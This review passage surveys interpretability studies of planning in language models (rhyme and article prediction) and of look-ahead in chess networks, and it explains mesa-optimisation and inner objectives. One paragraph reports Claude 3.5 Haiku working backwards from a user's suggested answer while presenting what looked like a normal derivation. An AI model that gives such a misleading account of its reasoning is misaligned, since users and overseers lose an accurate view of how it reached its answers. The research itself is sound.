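In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied the same couplet using a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, and a different tool. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation vector in words and a second copy to rebuild the vector from the description. At the line break, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. This alone is weak evidence, because the model writing the descriptions may guess a rabbit from the carrot, and the descriptions sometimes include false details.

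The researchers therefore edited a description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations at the line break only. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. One line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the steering worked only about half the time and produced some odd results, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter most at a different layer from the one they edited, or that it may be spread over several tokens. Either would make the target more complicated than a single word stored in one place.

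Lindsey and colleagues also found Haiku writing towards a target outside poetry. In another case study, a person suggested an answer to a calculation that was too hard for the model. Haiku wrote out what looked like a normal solution, but its attribution graph showed that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer to find an intermediate value that would lead to it. The target came from the prompt, so the model could do this without having considered any alternatives.

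### How much the couplet can support

Lindsey and colleagues' graphs give them a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published cases are ones where the method worked. They present the couplet as proof that the mechanism exists and don't claim that it is widespread, though they think it probably is. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word, or the model may have improvised.

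Haiku is also a closed model. Maar and colleagues object that outsiders can't reproduce the result, and that training a cross-layer transcoder takes days on an expensive processor even for a model of modest size. Work on open models has given mixed results. Jacopin (2026) reports in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that interventions at the line break have no effect in two small open models.

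Inaccuracies in the replacement model weaken some conclusions more than others. The suppression and injection experiments changed what Haiku itself wrote, so their results don't depend on the replacement model being accurate in every detail. They do depend on hand-made labels, but the researchers settled the labels and groups before measuring the effects. The usual concern about strong steering is more serious, since the researchers set some features to minus ten or plus fifteen times a normal level.

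The account of the intermediate steps is less certain. Like other circuits of this kind, the graph doesn't explain the attention weights. It may also show a calculation with several steps as a single connection, because a cross-layer feature can write directly into much later layers. If Haiku compared "rabbit" with "habit" over several layers, the graph might not show the comparison.

### Two candidate words

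Lindsey and colleagues interpret their result to mean that the model holds several possible planned words "in mind" at the same time. They count it as a sign of planning that the model considers multiple alternatives and that pushing it towards one of them changes what it writes. They doubt that this account can fully explain more complex plans, which are unlikely to correspond to a fixed bank of features, one for each option.

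The experiment shows that Haiku represented more than one candidate, which is one of the four marks of search. It did not test whether the model computed the consequences of each candidate. The "rabbit" features made "like" more likely, but a target can affect the wording of a line without the model working out how that line would go.

The researchers also didn't identify any feature that rated how good the finished line would be. The injections are slight evidence that the model made no such check, or only a weak one. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it", so a model that evaluated whole couplets would have had good reason to reject it, yet 73% of the lines ended with "green". But the injection may have been strong enough to override such a check.

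The experiments also don't show whether the model chose its target word by comparing outcomes. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the model's preferred word, "rabbit", but they report no test that left "rabbit" alone and changed only how good a line ending in "habit" would be. Even boosting the "habit" feature directly would show only that the two words compete.

A much simpler process would account for these observations. The sound of "grab it" would activate words that rhyme with it, the carrot would further activate "rabbit", and the most active word would have the most influence on the line. A model that improvised would combine sound and meaning in the same way when it reached the last word, but Haiku did so at the line break, early enough for the result to affect the rest of the sentence.

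## The case that networks learn to search: the evidence from chess

A network can learn to search without anyone building a search procedure into it. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its error, and on some tasks searching may be the best way to do that. Researchers have tested this idea closely in chess, especially on the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, which they ran without the engine's tree search.

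### Why training might favour a network that searches

Hubinger and colleagues describe training as an optimiser because it searches through possible settings of a network's parameters for those that score well on some measure, such as error in predicting the next token. They call this measure the base objective. If the trained network also searches, for example through possible moves or plans, they call it a "mesa-optimiser", or learned optimiser. It must rank its options by some standard, which is its inner objective.

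Programmers don't write the inner objective. Training can produce any objective that leads to good scores on the training data, and there may be several. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a network is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to look for routes to doors or for routes to red things, and nobody could tell which from its behaviour until it came across a blue door.

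Their main argument for expecting learned search concerns variety. The work of finding a good action can happen during training, which tunes rules of thumb, or later, when the network faces a particular situation. They measure this work in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still in the running. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy, and training has P bits to spend. Producing a network that can do x bits of searching by itself costs f(x) of them. Training has to spread the remainder over all N situations, whereas the network can apply its own x bits in full to whichever situation it is in. The best amount of search is then

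$$x^* = \arg\max_x\; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose, for illustration, that P = 2,000 and f(x) = 10x². With 20 kinds of situation, the best x is 1, and search raises the total for each situation from 100 bits to 100.5, a negligible gain. With 200 kinds, the best x is 10, and the total rises from 10 bits to 15.

A search procedure can also be a compact way to store a complicated policy. Listing every turn in one long maze may take more information than describing a general method for solving mazes. Training tends to favour simple functions, so a network trained on only that maze might still learn the general method. Chess has an enormous number of positions, but the same method, tree search guided by rules of thumb, works well in all of them.

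Other pressures work against search. If a network has little time to compute, training tends to favour rules of thumb worked out in advance. Hubinger and colleagues speculate that the shallowest circuit that solves a problem is never an optimiser. Training also proceeds by small improvements, and a search procedure may bring no benefit until most of its parts are in place. Bachmann and Nagarajan later demonstrated this difficulty with star graphs. The formula also assumes that nothing learned in one situation helps in another, though in chess a great deal does. The argument from compactness is weaker for a transformer than for a short computer program, because a transformer cannot reuse one stored search step across its layers.

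In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network that plays chess well without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Such networks now exist, so researchers can look inside them for this kind of search.

### Future moves in Leela's policy network

Leela's policy network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It processes the 64 squares of the board much as a language model processes tokens, with a residual stream for each square. The score for a move depends only on the final vectors at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would similarly store future moves on the squares involved in them.

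In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black must take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting each side's turn as one move. If the network looks ahead, what it computes at h4 should affect whether it plays the knight to g6.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move. To remove puzzles that simple rules of thumb might solve, they discarded any where a chess network with only 390,000 parameters gave one of the winning side's moves more than a 10% chance. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50%, and the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or one in forty. The findings therefore concern hard positions with one forced line that Leela solves. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

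In their first experiment, they altered the board slightly so that the winning first move no longer worked, then patched activations from the altered board into the network's run on the original, one square and one layer at a time. In layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the winning first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take its probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's landing square and the altered square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55, enough to take the probability from 50% to about 37%. In later layers, the third move's landing square lost its importance and the first move's landing square became important instead, as if the information had moved from one to the other.

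Part of the route runs through a single attention head, number 12 in layer 12. Each attention part consists of several heads, which compute their own weights. This head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares. Jenner and colleagues set only one of them to zero, the weight that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the right move by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

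In the third experiment, a probe trained to predict the third move from the network's activations reached 92% accuracy after layer 12, while probes on a copy of the network with random weights reached 15%. The two interventions indicate that the network also uses this information.

A further test comes closest to the second mark of search, computing the consequences of a candidate move. The network has 78 heads whose attention follows the way a knight, a bishop or a rook moves. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the piece making that move from reading the square it landed on. If a rook made the third move, for example, the rook heads could no longer pass on what it would attack from that square. The log odds of the right first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

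These results are hard to explain if the network only recognises good-looking moves from the current position. They are less decisive against the possibility that it has learned elaborate tactical patterns. It might treat h4 as important because the arrangement of pieces resembles known positions in which a rook gives mate there. A crude pattern is unlikely to explain the results, because the altered boards were chosen so that the changes hardly affected the tiny network, but a subtle pattern still could.

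The effects were also weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. The two squares were the same in 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. They usually matched because the opponent captured a sacrificed piece, so some of the mechanism may be specific to sacrifices. Jenner and colleagues tested look-ahead along only one line of play, and they state that they did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search.

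### Longer lines and rival moves

A general look-ahead procedure should work at more than one distance, while memorised patterns might need a separate mechanism for each. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments on the same network to the fifth and seventh moves. The head in layer 12 also carried information back from the fifth move and, more weakly, from the seventh. It responded most when a piece landed on a square, the opponent's reply landed on the same square, and the next move went somewhere else, whether this sequence came at moves one to three or later in the line.

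The strength of the effect depended heavily on the type of puzzle. Patching the fifth move's landing square had a large effect in some types and almost none in others. The seventh move (the player's fourth, counting both sides' turns) seemed to be near the limit, since patching its square had a small effect and a probe could read it only slightly better than from a random network. Reusing one mechanism at several distances is what a search procedure would do, but Cruz also describes the mechanism as pattern matching, and says the experiments can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

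We can roughly check whether a network searches, without examining its internals, by measuring how well it solves longer problems. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) tested BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network, on positions with a forced checkmate. Here, a mate in two means the winning side makes two moves.

| Forced mate in | Puzzles solved without search |
|---|---|
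| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

A puzzle counted as solved only if every move kept the forced mate, so longer puzzles left more chances for error. If the rest of a mate in five is about as hard as an ordinary mate in four, BT4 finds the first move about 75% of the time. The gradual decline in accuracy as mates get longer could mean that BT4 looks ahead, but less reliably at greater distances. It could also mean that BT4 recognises patterns and has learned fewer of the long ones.

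Cruz also interfered with the option the network rejects, which is the test that best separates search from a remembered destination. From more than four million puzzles, Cruz selected about 600 in which Leela gave each of two first moves, A and B, a probability of at least 30% and gave one particular continuation after each a high probability. Patching the landing square of the third move in the line starting with B often made the network more likely to begin with A, and the reverse held for the third move in A's line. The network's choice between the two moves therefore depended on what it had computed about a later stage of the line it might reject.

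Some of this is automatic because the probabilities have to add up to one, so anything that lowers the score of B raises the probability of A. But a network could search this way, by following each line separately, scoring its first move, and leaving the comparison to the final step. The important finding is that the score of B depended on a later move in B's line. So with two lines, the network shows signs of all four marks of search.

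The evidence is thin, however. The effects were smaller than in the experiments with one line, and each type of puzzle Cruz reports had between 36 and 111 examples. Cruz also chose positions where the opponent's reply was predictable. A proper chess search has to consider several replies and assume the opponent will pick the most damaging one, and this experiment doesn't show that the network does this.

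Work on BT4 is also consistent with the network processing different lines separately. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke down both the attention parts and the MLPs into features, so their circuits include the attention step that the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku left unexplained. For each position, they identified the 100 features with the most influence on each of the network's top two moves. On average, the two sets shared roughly 13 features, but only about 3 in positions where the network ranked one move clearly above the other. In those clear positions, removing a feature changed later features on the same move's pathway by 67.1% on average, but features on the other move's pathway by only 1.8%.

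Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning, and we would expect it from a wide, shallow search. But the network's design also encourages this separation, because each move's score comes from its own pair of squares. Features for different moves would therefore tend to collect in different places even if the network judged every move by rules of thumb.

One example from Lin and colleagues is evidence against any thorough search. White could checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. The probability did depend partly on whether the queen move would work. One feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends, and when Lin and colleagues copied its activation onto h7, the probability of the queen move fell to 9.3%. But when they removed a white pawn on g2, which had no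 apparent bearing on the checkmate, the probability rose to 91.7%. A procedure that checked each legal move for checkmate would have found this one with or without the pawn.

### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

A larger body of evidence suggests that the network often computes a winning line without playing it, so the queen move may not be an isolated blunder. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) adapted the logit lens to the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. For each layer, this gives the move that the network would play if the later layers added nothing. Play improved unevenly with depth. The rating was about 1,000 at layer 5, about 1,100 at layer 11, and 2,268 in the full network.

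*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports a related pattern in Maia, another chess network that plays without search and can imitate different skill levels. The attention heads that matter for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, lie deeper in the network when the skill setting is higher. Stronger play may need a longer chain of steps, but those steps could be look-ahead or more elaborate recognition.

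Sandmann and colleagues found many puzzles in which the network ranked the right move first in a middle layer but not in its final output. They call these forgotten puzzles. They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones, using the same selection criteria as Jenner and colleagues. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the network could find all the later moves when given the right first move. In 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line ended in checkmate.

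A middle layer might find the right move by luck, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect. Cutting the single link in layer 12 again lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the attention part of the last layer, which left only the last MLP to overturn it.

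Of the puzzles in which the network dropped the winning move, 87.3% had a winning line that involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues examined this using measures such as king safety from the hand-written evaluation of an older version of Stockfish. The early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, and the late layers shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. They argue that the network has learned a general preference for caution because it usually works in ordinary games, and that this preference sometimes overrides a correct calculation.

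They tested this explanation by steering the network. Adding a vector at layer 13 made it put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it gained 519 solutions and lost 129. Random vectors helped far less. These results support the explanation, but the steered network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, so steering did more than release suppressed answers. It may have made the network more aggressive in general, which helps with puzzles because their solutions are so often sacrifices.

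Leela has a second output, the value head, which estimates the chances of winning from a position. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the right move above the position after the move that the network chose. Each rating takes a separate forward pass, so the network did not necessarily have them when it chose. But a general inability to judge the resulting positions can't explain the failure.

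The forgotten puzzles show that a network with a look-ahead circuit can work out where the winning line goes and still choose the wrong move. The look-ahead raises the probability of the line's first move, but something else determines the final choice. A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that a network did not look ahead.

The evidence fits a simpler explanation for the preference for safe play than an inner objective: the late layers apply a rule of thumb to the moves, regardless of what the look-ahead has found. Although nobody specified the preference, it would be an inner objective only if the network used it to rank the lines of play it follows.

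### A network trained on the results of search

Sceptics can object that Leela's look-ahead may only be a result of training it to imitate search. Its training data came from games that an earlier network played using Monte Carlo tree search. In each position, the search visited promising moves more often than others, and Leela's policy network learned to reproduce each move's share of the visits.

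The objection is correct that this was a favourable case, because looking ahead is unusually useful to a network trained to predict the outcome of a search. But the training target for a position contains only the visits to the immediate moves. In the example puzzle, the target would assign most of the visits to the knight move to g6 and would not include the later rook move to h4. If the network represents the rook move while choosing the knight move, it has learned to do so because it helps, not because the target included it. Training a network to imitate a search can evidently lead it to compute some of what the search computed.

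Sandmann and colleagues also tested whether the network forgets these puzzles' solutions because of its training target, since a search that preferred safe moves would train the network to prefer them too. They ran the original training search on the forgotten puzzles, and it gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average. If these positions had occurred in training, the target would have favored the solution. The override is therefore an error in the network, which seems to apply a preference for safe moves from ordinary positions to exceptional ones.

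Miłosz and colleagues argue that imitating a search prepares a network poorly for playing without one, and they trained BT4 further on games it played against itself without search. After about 2,000 training steps, it solved 81% of the mates in four, up from 77%, and its rating rose by at most 17 points. BT4 improved without a search to copy, but it had already learned from search results, so the experiment doesn't show that look-ahead would have emerged without them.

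They trained another copy of BT4 on puzzles alone. Its accuracy on a set of 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating as a player dropped by 258 points. Solving puzzles and playing well are different skills, and the evidence for look-ahead comes almost entirely from puzzles. In ordinary positions, where there may be no forced line to follow, the network could rely much more on rules of thumb.

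### From the chessboard to text

Leela is also not a language model. It receives the whole position at once, and every square can attend to every other. Each possible move has a natural place on the board where the network can store information about it. A language model choosing its next word has no positions yet for the words that will follow, so it would have to store any rival continuations in the vectors for the text so far. Chess also has clear outcomes, and the selected puzzles have predictable replies, while most sentences can continue acceptably in many ways. Jenner and colleagues therefore present their result as proof that look-ahead mechanisms can arise in a network that nobody built to demonstrate them, and say that it allows no immediate conclusions about language models.

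Language models that play chess would be a closer test, but they have been weaker players. In April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported that no language model was known to have reached competition level by reasoning in words. It described OpenAI's o3, which won an exhibition tournament in 2025, as the best reasoning model at chess. Stronger models have appeared since, but skill that comes from written reasoning would be little evidence about whether a model searches inside a forward pass.

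*Mixture of Masters* (2026) is more directly relevant because it trains small language models to predict the next move from the written record of a game, with no external search. According to the paper, language models rely on the course of the game so far, not only on the current position. This makes the Leela experiments difficult to repeat on them, because an experimenter would have to find where the model tracks the board before looking for a future move on it.

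## Does a stored rhyme word shape the words before it?

The first dispute is whether a language model's representation of a later word has any effect before the model reaches that word. The "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku had such an effect, but that model is closed. Researchers have since run related tests on open models, which anyone can download and examine, mainly from Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. Some conclude that planning is universal, others that most of these models hardly plan at all.

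### One word ahead: "a" or "an"

Hanna and Ameisen tested planning one word ahead, where a noun determines the article before it. They gave 458 descriptions, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", to five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They put a completed example first so that the models would continue with an article and a noun. A model that chooses the noun only after writing the article will often get the article wrong.

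All five models wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The 105 cases that needed "an" are more informative, because "a" is the more common article. In those cases, the two smallest models always wrote "a", the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters sometimes wrote "an", and the model with 14 billion parameters wrote "an" more than 80% of the time. The smaller models could often produce the right answer, but it didn't shape the word before it. In a similar task about counting animals, they wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb.

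In the 14-billion-parameter model's feature circuits, features for accounting are already active at the word "is". They strengthen features that promote the word "accountant", and those strengthen features that promote "an". When Hanna and Ameisen set the features for the planned word to zero in cases the models had got right, "an" became less likely. When they multiplied the features by five in cases the models had got wrong, "an" became much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither change had much effect where the right article was "a", which a model can produce by default. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

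The "accountant" feature raises the score of "an" partly through intermediate features that promote "an". To test the simpler explanation, that its output just happens to resemble the vector for "an", Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. The effects became much weaker. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, in which case it would not be planning. This is less plausible for the counting task, where the model has to choose between "is" and "are" before a number it has just worked out.

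Maar and colleagues found a similar effect in all 23 open models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used pairs of nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", and added a steering vector to one token at or near the end of a question. The target noun became more common in the answers, and the choice between "a" and "an" shifted to match.

This alone doesn't show which change caused the other. The vector might have pushed the model towards "an", and the model might then have picked a noun to fit. A small experiment on Gemma3 27B helps to settle this. One question said that there were 7 keys and that 4 were lost, and the answer began "Now there". Steering towards the answer "1" made the model write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When the researchers typed "is" without steering, the model never went on to write "1". The vector must therefore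 have carried information about the number as well as the verb. But steering worked unusually well on this question. Across all the test questions whose answer was 3, it produced "1" in only 9% of cases.

### Steering a rhyme in 23 models

A rhyme is a harder test because several words come before it. Maar and colleagues prepared first lines that ended in ten different sounds, with 105 lines for each sound. They computed the steering vectors from 85 lines per sound and tested them on the other 20. Each model wrote 50 second lines for every test line.

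Adding the vector at the last word of the first line redirected the rhyme in all 23 models. Except for two of the weakest rhymers, the models produced the new sound about as often as they had produced the original one without steering. For instance, after a first line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

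The words before the rhyme changed too, but they might have changed without suiting the new rhyme better. To test this, the researchers removed the last word of each second line and asked the model to supply one again without seeing the first line. Without the first line, the model has no sign that it is completing a rhyme or which sound to use. If "And stood for years, enduring every" still leads to "trick", or to another word with that sound, more often than chance, the line itself must favour that ending. In every model, the new last word had the original rhyme sound more often than it had each of the other sounds, on average. Lines written under steering led to the steered sound at a similar rate.

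A shared topic could explain part of the unsteered result, since a line about a bird may lead to "sing" whether or not the model was planning a rhyme. It explains the steered result less well, because the second line leads to "light" even though the first is still about a bird. It is harder to rule out that the model improvises, continuing a line until a rhyming word fits and then stopping. The words just before the end would then suit the rhyme even if the model had not planned it when the line began.

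In Gemma2 9B, the researchers also traced how the rhyme reaches the later words. Two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, read from the last word of the first line and from the line break. One couplet began with a house built of "reddish brick", and the model preferred to end the second line with "every trick". Steered towards a different sound, it preferred "sun and rain". To compare the two endings, the researchers subtracted the score of the first word of the original ending from that of the steered one. The difference was −2.6 without steering and 5.48 with it. They then removed the steering but gave the two heads the outputs they had produced under steering, and the difference came to 4.61. The share of the steering effect that the two heads recovered was therefore

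$$\frac{4.61-(-2.6)}{5.48-(-2.6)} \approx 0.89$$

In the four couplets analysed, the share ranged from 59% to 93%. The heads read from the same two places throughout the second line but made a significant difference only at certain positions, usually towards the end of the line.

Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is "a universal mechanism", present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. But for each model they report results from the layer and position where steering worked best, so their rates show how well steering can redirect a rhyme, not how much the model normally relies on that position. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, adds that the steering vectors differ greatly in length between models, so multiplying each by 1.5 does not steer every model equally strongly. This weakens comparisons between models more than it weakens the finding that steering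 works.

### Does the new line fit the new rhyme?

Hanna and Ameisen found less evidence of planning in couplets. They gave their Qwen-3 models 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model completed them with a true rhyme about 60% of the time. Their analysis of its circuits indicates that it begins the second line with little preparation for the rhyme. Features that become active near the end of a line then make the model attend to the end of the first line, and this attention carries the rhyme sound forward.

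Interventions supported this account. When the researchers strengthened the end-of-line features early in the second line, all but the smallest model produced a rhyme more than two words too soon, and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they suppressed the features, the same models rarely rhymed.

The researchers then weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. In the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the words before the rhyme also changed more than they would from random sampling alone.

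To find out whether the changed words prepared for the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line. They then had the model finish each line while still steering it towards the new sound. If the steered line led up to that sound, the model should have produced the new rhyme more often from it, but it did so about equally often from both. In these models, the stored sound influenced the last word and changed the words before it, but it did not clearly make them lead up to the rhyme.

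The researchers did find traces of planning over short phrases. In a few couplets, a feature that promotes "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they strengthened such features while a model continued an unrelated children's story, the model sometimes worked the promoted word into a suitable phrase, such as "had a recurring dream". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only 10% of the outputs contained the promoted word, made sense and adapted the preceding words to it.

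### Where models keep the rhyme

*Where's the Plan?*, by Nicole Ma and Nick Rui, asks whether open models store the rhyme at the line break, as Haiku did, and whether they use it. Ma and Rui first trained probes on ordinary text to see how far ahead a model's words can be predicted from its activations. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. Eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than a baseline that used only token frequency.

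In couplets, the rhyme came eight tokens after the line break on average, yet probes at the line break predicted it far better than probes had predicted ordinary text at that distance. They also did clearly better than probes at the first word of the second line in every Gemma-3 model and in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models. In these models, the line break therefore held information about the rhyme that the next position lacked. The smaller Qwen3 and Llama-3 models showed no clear difference between the two positions.

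The probes might only have detected a copy of the first line's sound that the model never used. Ma and Rui tested this by patching, with five pairs of prompts and 20 completions of each. One pair differed only in whether the first line ended in "fright" or "fear". If they patched activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and the model then wrote "and hoped that someone would appear", the patched-in activations had determined the rhyme.

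Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information stored at the line break. In its early layers, patching the last word, "fright", changed the rhyme, but patching the line break did not. This reversed at around layer 30 of 62, and by layer 33 patching the line break produced the other rhyme 63% of the time (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the last word changed the rhyme at every layer, but patching the line break had almost no effect, even though a probe could decode the rhyme there.

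Ma and Rui traced the transfer in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. They recorded these heads' outputs at the line break in a run where only the rhyme word was different, then inserted them into a normal run. The model produced the other rhyme 57% of the time, which is about 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break in the best layer. Doing the same with five randomly chosen heads had no effect. The percentages are rough because they come from only five pairs of prompts, but steering vectors for ten rhyme sounds showed the same contrast between the three models. Maar and colleagues had also found that steering at the line break worked well in Gemma-3-27B and the older Gemma-2-9B, but not in the other models they tested.

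Jacopin examined small models more closely. In one set of tests on Gemma 2 2B, injecting a word's feature at the line break made that word the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 cases, but did not change the rhyme. A typical result, with "around" injected, was "Around the beach he soon found out". Jacopin then replaced the model's entire state at the line break, at every layer, with the state from a poem whose previous line ended in a different sound. The rhyme changed to that sound in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The two states differed, so the line break held some trace of the word before it, but that trace hardly affected the rhyme.

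The result also corrects Jacopin's earlier claim that tests on small models replicated the Haiku finding. In those tests, the position that mattered was the last token before the rhyme word, where an intervention may simply push the model towards the next word.

### Planning and improvising in code

Poetry is unusual because convention determines roughly where the important word will come. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that should work at any distance and on any text. A feature counts as planning if it promotes a later token and if suppressing it changes the next token, changes at least one token between the next and the later one, and makes the later token disappear. If a feature promotes the later token but matters only immediately before it, the model counts as improvising.

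Given the couplet about the carrot, Gemma-2-2B continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature passed the test. Features for the sound and for the idea of compulsion in "had to grab it" combined only at the last word. Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find this kind of improvisation in Haiku.

The same model sometimes passed the test when it wrote code. Nainani and colleagues took 60 short programming tasks that it could solve and labelled 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvising. They left cases unlabelled if the later token was already in the prompt or if suppressing the feature produced nonsense. In one planning case, the program had to sort pairs by their second item, which the programming language numbers as item 1. A feature that promotes "1" was active eight tokens before the "1", when the model was about to write a comma after the list's name. When the researchers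 suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

This is weaker evidence than the "accountant" circuit. Closing the bracket removes the later "1" regardless of what the suppressed feature represented. The earliest feature responsible was also in the first layer, at the word "sorted", where the model has computed very little about the program. That feature may reflect a learned association between sorting and a later "1" more than a decision about this program.

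The labels get some support from a comparison with the model before instruction tuning, the further training that teaches it to follow requests. The earlier version solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, features for the correct "2" and for a wrong minus sign were both active, and the model followed the minus sign. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct formula, so in this case it had planned, but for the wrong token.

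### Why the results seem to conflict

Maar et al. and Hanna and Ameisen both studied Qwen3 models, including the 14-billion-parameter model, yet one group reports planning in couplets and the other reports very little. Their measurements are compatible because the two groups applied different tests to the words before the rhyme.

| Study | Where the researchers intervened | Test of the earlier words | Result |
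|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | Last word or line break, whichever worked best | Does the line alone lead to the rhyme more often than chance? | Yes, in all 23 models |
| Hanna and Ameisen | End of the first line | Does the steered line suit the new rhyme better than the original line does? | No clear difference |
| *Where's the Plan?* | Last word and line break, separately | None, only the rhyme counted | Line break matters only in Gemma-3-27B |
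| Nainani and colleagues | Any earlier token | Do the next token and a token in between change? | In 13 of 24 labelled coding tasks, but not in the couplet |
| Jacopin | Line break | What does the model write in the rest of the line? | The first word changes, the rhyme does not |

Maar and colleagues removed the first line before asking the model for the last word again, so even a slight preference in the remaining words could show up. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering, which both push the model towards a particular sound whatever the second line says, and this could hide a slight preference. The first test would therefore detect a small influence on the earlier words that the second would miss.

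Much of the remaining conflict comes from where experimenters intervene. An experimenter who intervenes only at the line break will find no effect in most open models, because these models keep taking the sound directly from the earlier rhyme word. This result rules out the line break as the place where the sound is stored, but it does not show that the rhyme has no influence until the end of the next line. A model that does pass the sound through the line break may not have selected an ending for that line yet.

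### A remembered sound and a chosen word

Most of the rhyme experiments changed a sound, which is much less specific than a word. When a model processes "wing", its activations at that token include how the word sounds. If later positions use this information, the model is storing the sound to rhyme with, much as it stores a character's name. Steering at "wing" changes the stored sound, and therefore the rhyme. Maar and colleagues count this as forward planning because their definition covers any property of the later word, including its sound.

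A remembered sound could affect the middle of the line even if the model hasn't yet chosen a rhyme word. If the line has to end in "-ight", "golden" is a slightly better choice than usual because "golden light" is a common phrase. The model could learn many small preferences like this and still not choose between "light", "night" and "sight" until the end of the line.

Separating the two possibilities requires changing the word while keeping the sound. Maar and colleagues tried this with "light" and "night", after a first line ending in "tight". Steering at the line break changed how often the line ended in the target word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. These figures are rough, because the researchers used only one test line and computed the vectors from a handful of couplets. But they are lower than the figures for rhyme sounds with the same method, and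 the researchers suggest that planning for a specific word may emerge only in larger models. Ma and Rui counted any word with the right sound as a success, so the transfer to the line break they found in Gemma-3-27B could also involve only the sound.

The "accountant" case gives better evidence that a model chooses a specific word in advance, because the features represent the noun itself and affect the article before it. The nearest equivalent for a whole line is injecting "green" into Haiku, which made most of the resulting lines end in that exact word. A model that stored only the sound of "grab it" would not produce this result. The results from open models are good evidence that they plan a specific word one word ahead and keep a sound available over a whole line.

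### Scale and distance

Larger models within a family generally do better on these tests, but size alone doesn't determine how they do it. Gemma2 9B passes rhyme information through the line break, while Llama-3.1-70B does not, though it has nearly eight times as many parameters. Ma and Rui do not know whether Gemma-3-27B's architecture or its training accounts for the difference.

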